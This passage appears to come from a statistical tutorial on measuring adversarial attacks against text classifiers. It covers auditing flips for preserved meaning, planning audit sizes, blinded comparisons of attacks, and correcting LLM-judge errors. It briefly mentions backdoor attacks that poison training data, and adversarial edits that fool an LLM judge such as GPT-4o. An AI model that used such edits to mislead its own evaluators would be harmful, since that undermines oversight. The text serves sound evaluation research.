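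The worst recent result comes from fact-checking. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports a human check in which only 7% of the attack's outputs kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense, despite good scores on automatic measures. A factual claim is easier to change by accident than the sentiment of a review. Also, 96% of the outputs came from attacks on a classifier trained to resist them. Such a classifier may resist most edits that preserve meaning, so the attacks that succeed are mainly those that changed the meaning and made the new label correct.

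### Correcting the success rate

The corrected figure is

valid success rate = ASR × share of audited flips that kept their sentiment

In the TextAttack example, the attack flipped the model's prediction on 128 of 157 texts. Suppose readers check 100 of the 128 flips, drawn at random, and find that 60 kept their sentiment. The valid success rate is then 0.815 × 0.60, or 48.9%.

Both factors are estimates, so the interval has to allow for both. When two independent estimates are multiplied, their relative variances approximately add. A relative variance is the variance divided by the square of the estimate, and for a share k/n it simplifies to 1/k − 1/n. The standard error is therefore

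0.489 × √[(1/128 − 1/157) + (1/60 − 1/100)] = 0.489 × √(0.0014 + 0.0067) = 0.044

The margin is 1.96 times this, or 8.6 points, so the valid success rate is about 49%, plus or minus 9 points. The audit contributes 82% of the variance. Attacking a hundred times as many texts with the same audit would only reduce the margin to 7.8 points. Reading the other 28 flips would reduce it just as much.

If readers check every flip, the formula is unnecessary. With 77 valid flips, the valid success rate is 77/157, and the Wilson interval runs from 41% to 57%.

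The valid success rate measures the attack as the evaluator ran it, so it can understate how many reviews have a valid edit that would fool the classifier. The search stops at the first edit that flips the prediction, even if that edit is invalid, and might have found a valid one if it had continued.

### How many flips to audit

To plan the audit, the evaluator needs a guess v at the share of flips that will be valid, perhaps from reading 30 of them. If the attack broke k of n texts and R is the expected valid success rate, a margin of h requires an audit of

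m = (1/v − 1)/[(h/(1.96R))² − (1/k − 1/n)]

Suppose an attack flipped the model's prediction on 540 of 900 reviews and v is 60%, so R is 36%. A margin of error of 5 percentage points on R then requires auditing about 156 of the flips.

| Flips audited, of 540 | Margin on the valid success rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 8.4 points |
| 100 | 6.1 points |
| 200 | 4.5 points |
| 540 | 3.1 points |

A margin of 3 points would require attacking more reviews, because even having people read every flip here would leave a wider margin. If v were 90%, auditing about 75 flips would be enough for a margin of 5 points.

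### When two attacks swap places

In the earlier paired example, attack A broke 540 of 900 reviews and attack B broke 504 (p = 0.003). Suppose 60% of A's label changes are valid and 80% of B's are. The valid success rates are then 36.0% for A and 44.8% for B, so B is the better attack. The p-value was correct, but it was calculated from all label changes, valid or not.

Auditing only one of the attacks, or comparing an audited rate with a published ASR, would be unfair to the audited attack. The two audits should also use the same reviews. If A's flips happened to come from lukewarm reviews and B's from emphatic ones, A would seem to change the sentiment more often. A sound audit could work like this:

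1. Draw 300 of the 900 attacked reviews at random and collect every flip that either attack produced on them. Here that would be about 350 texts.
2. Add some unedited reviews that are not among the 300, then shuffle everything and remove the names of the attacks.
3. Ask readers whether each text is positive, negative or unclear, without showing them the original text or its label.
4. Give no reader two versions of the same review.

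*The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) used a similar design to study backdoor attacks, which plant altered texts in a classifier's training data. After a practice round with examples, workers labelled 220 shuffled texts from several methods as positive, negative or unclear. In this audit, part of the success of some rival methods came from texts whose sentiment no longer matched their label.

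Hiding the attacks' names matters because researchers, and anyone they brief, may favor the researchers' own method. The unedited reviews show how often readers disagree with the dataset's labels when there was no attack, whether because of careless reading, unclear writing or an occasional wrong label in IMDB.

With this design, each attack either produces a valid flip on a review or doesn't, so McNemar's test applies again to the 300 reviews. Suppose A produces valid flips on 108 reviews and B on 134, including 30 where only A does and 56 where only B does. Then z is 26/√86 = 2.8 and p is about 0.005, this time in B's favour.

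### When readers disagree

The rule for counting unclear texts can affect the result more than sampling error does. Suppose that of the 100 audited flips in the TextAttack example, 60 kept their sentiment, 25 reversed it and 15 were unclear.

| Treatment of the 15 unclear flips | Share valid | Valid success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as invalid | 60% | 49% |
| Leave out | 71% | 58% |
| Count as valid | 75% | 61% |

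If the original reviews were clear, the most defensible choice is to count the unclear texts as invalid, since mislabelling a text that people can't label either is hardly a fault in the classifier. The evaluator should choose the rule before the audit and report the number of unclear texts, so that readers can apply a different rule.

Having several people read each text reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If each reader is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 97% of the time. The gain is smaller in practice because readers make mistakes on the same ambiguous texts. Extra readers don't enlarge the sample, so the margin of error for 100 flips with five ratings each should still be calculated from a sample size of 100.

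### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A language model can read thousands of flips cheaply, but its mistakes bias the result. Let q₁ be the share of valid flips that the judge marks as valid, and q₀ the share of invalid flips that it marks as invalid. If the true valid share is v, the judge will mark as valid a share

s = q₁v + (1 − q₀)(1 − v)

With q₁ = 90% and q₀ = 70%, a true share of 30% would appear as 48%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for v to get the Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978:

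v = (s + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The correction also applies to human readers. Participants in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues gave the original label to 88.8% of unedited texts and 71.9% of edited ones. If they were also 88.8% accurate on edited texts, whether or not the edit changed the correct label, then about 78% of the edited texts kept their original label.

The evaluator has to estimate q₁ and q₀ from flips that people have labelled, and this adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected share as

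[s(1 − s)/n + (1 − v)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + v²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁]/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here n is the number of flips that only the judge reads, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers that people found valid and invalid. (For the final interval, they also add a few imaginary successes and failures, as in the Agresti-Coull interval.) The denominator is small when the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable, and also describes an alternative called PPI++. This starts from the human result and adjusts it by a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's rates on the two sets of flips:

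v = human share + λ × (judge's share on the unaudited flips − judge's share on the audited ones)

λ is set to minimise the variance. Suppose an attack produced 740 flips. People read a random 200 and find 133 valid. The judge marks 120 of those 133 as valid and 20 of the other 67, or 140 of the 200. It also marks 400 of the remaining 540 as valid.

| Method | Share of flips valid | Margin |
|---|---|---|
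| People only, 200 flips | 66.5% | 6.5 points |
| Judge only, uncorrected | 74.1% | 3.7 points, ignoring the judge's errors |
| Rogan-Gladen | 73.2% | 9.9 points |
| PPI++, with λ = 0.47 | 68.4% | 5.5 points |

With a judge this weak, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise than the human audit alone, and PPI++ improves on the audit only slightly. The correction helps more when the judge is accurate and there are many flips. If the judge were right 95% of the time on both kinds of flip and labeled 5,400 of them, the same 200 human labels would give a Rogan-Gladen margin of about 3.6 points.

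PPI++ assumes that the audited flips are a random draw from all the flips. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works if the audited flips have a different mix of valid and invalid cases from the full set, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) assumes constant error rates when it applies the correction to 65,704 pairs of items from peer reviews, and lists this as a limitation. In a calibration set, GPT-5.4 had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones.

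The assumption is especially doubtful for adversarial text, because edits that fool the classifier can also fool the judge. In tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o labelled 91.5% of unedited short film reviews correctly, but 71.7% of direct attacks on a small version of GPT-4o succeeded on such reviews. A judge's accuracy on unedited reviews therefore doesn't show how accurate it is on flips, and GPT-4o may have been fooled by some of the flips it marked as changed.

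Comparing two attacks doesn't remove the problem. Kaplan points out that a judge's biases cancel when they are the same on both sides of a comparison, but a judge may handle one attack's misspellings correctly and be misled by another's synonyms. The evaluator should have people label flips from each attack and estimate the judge's error rates separately.
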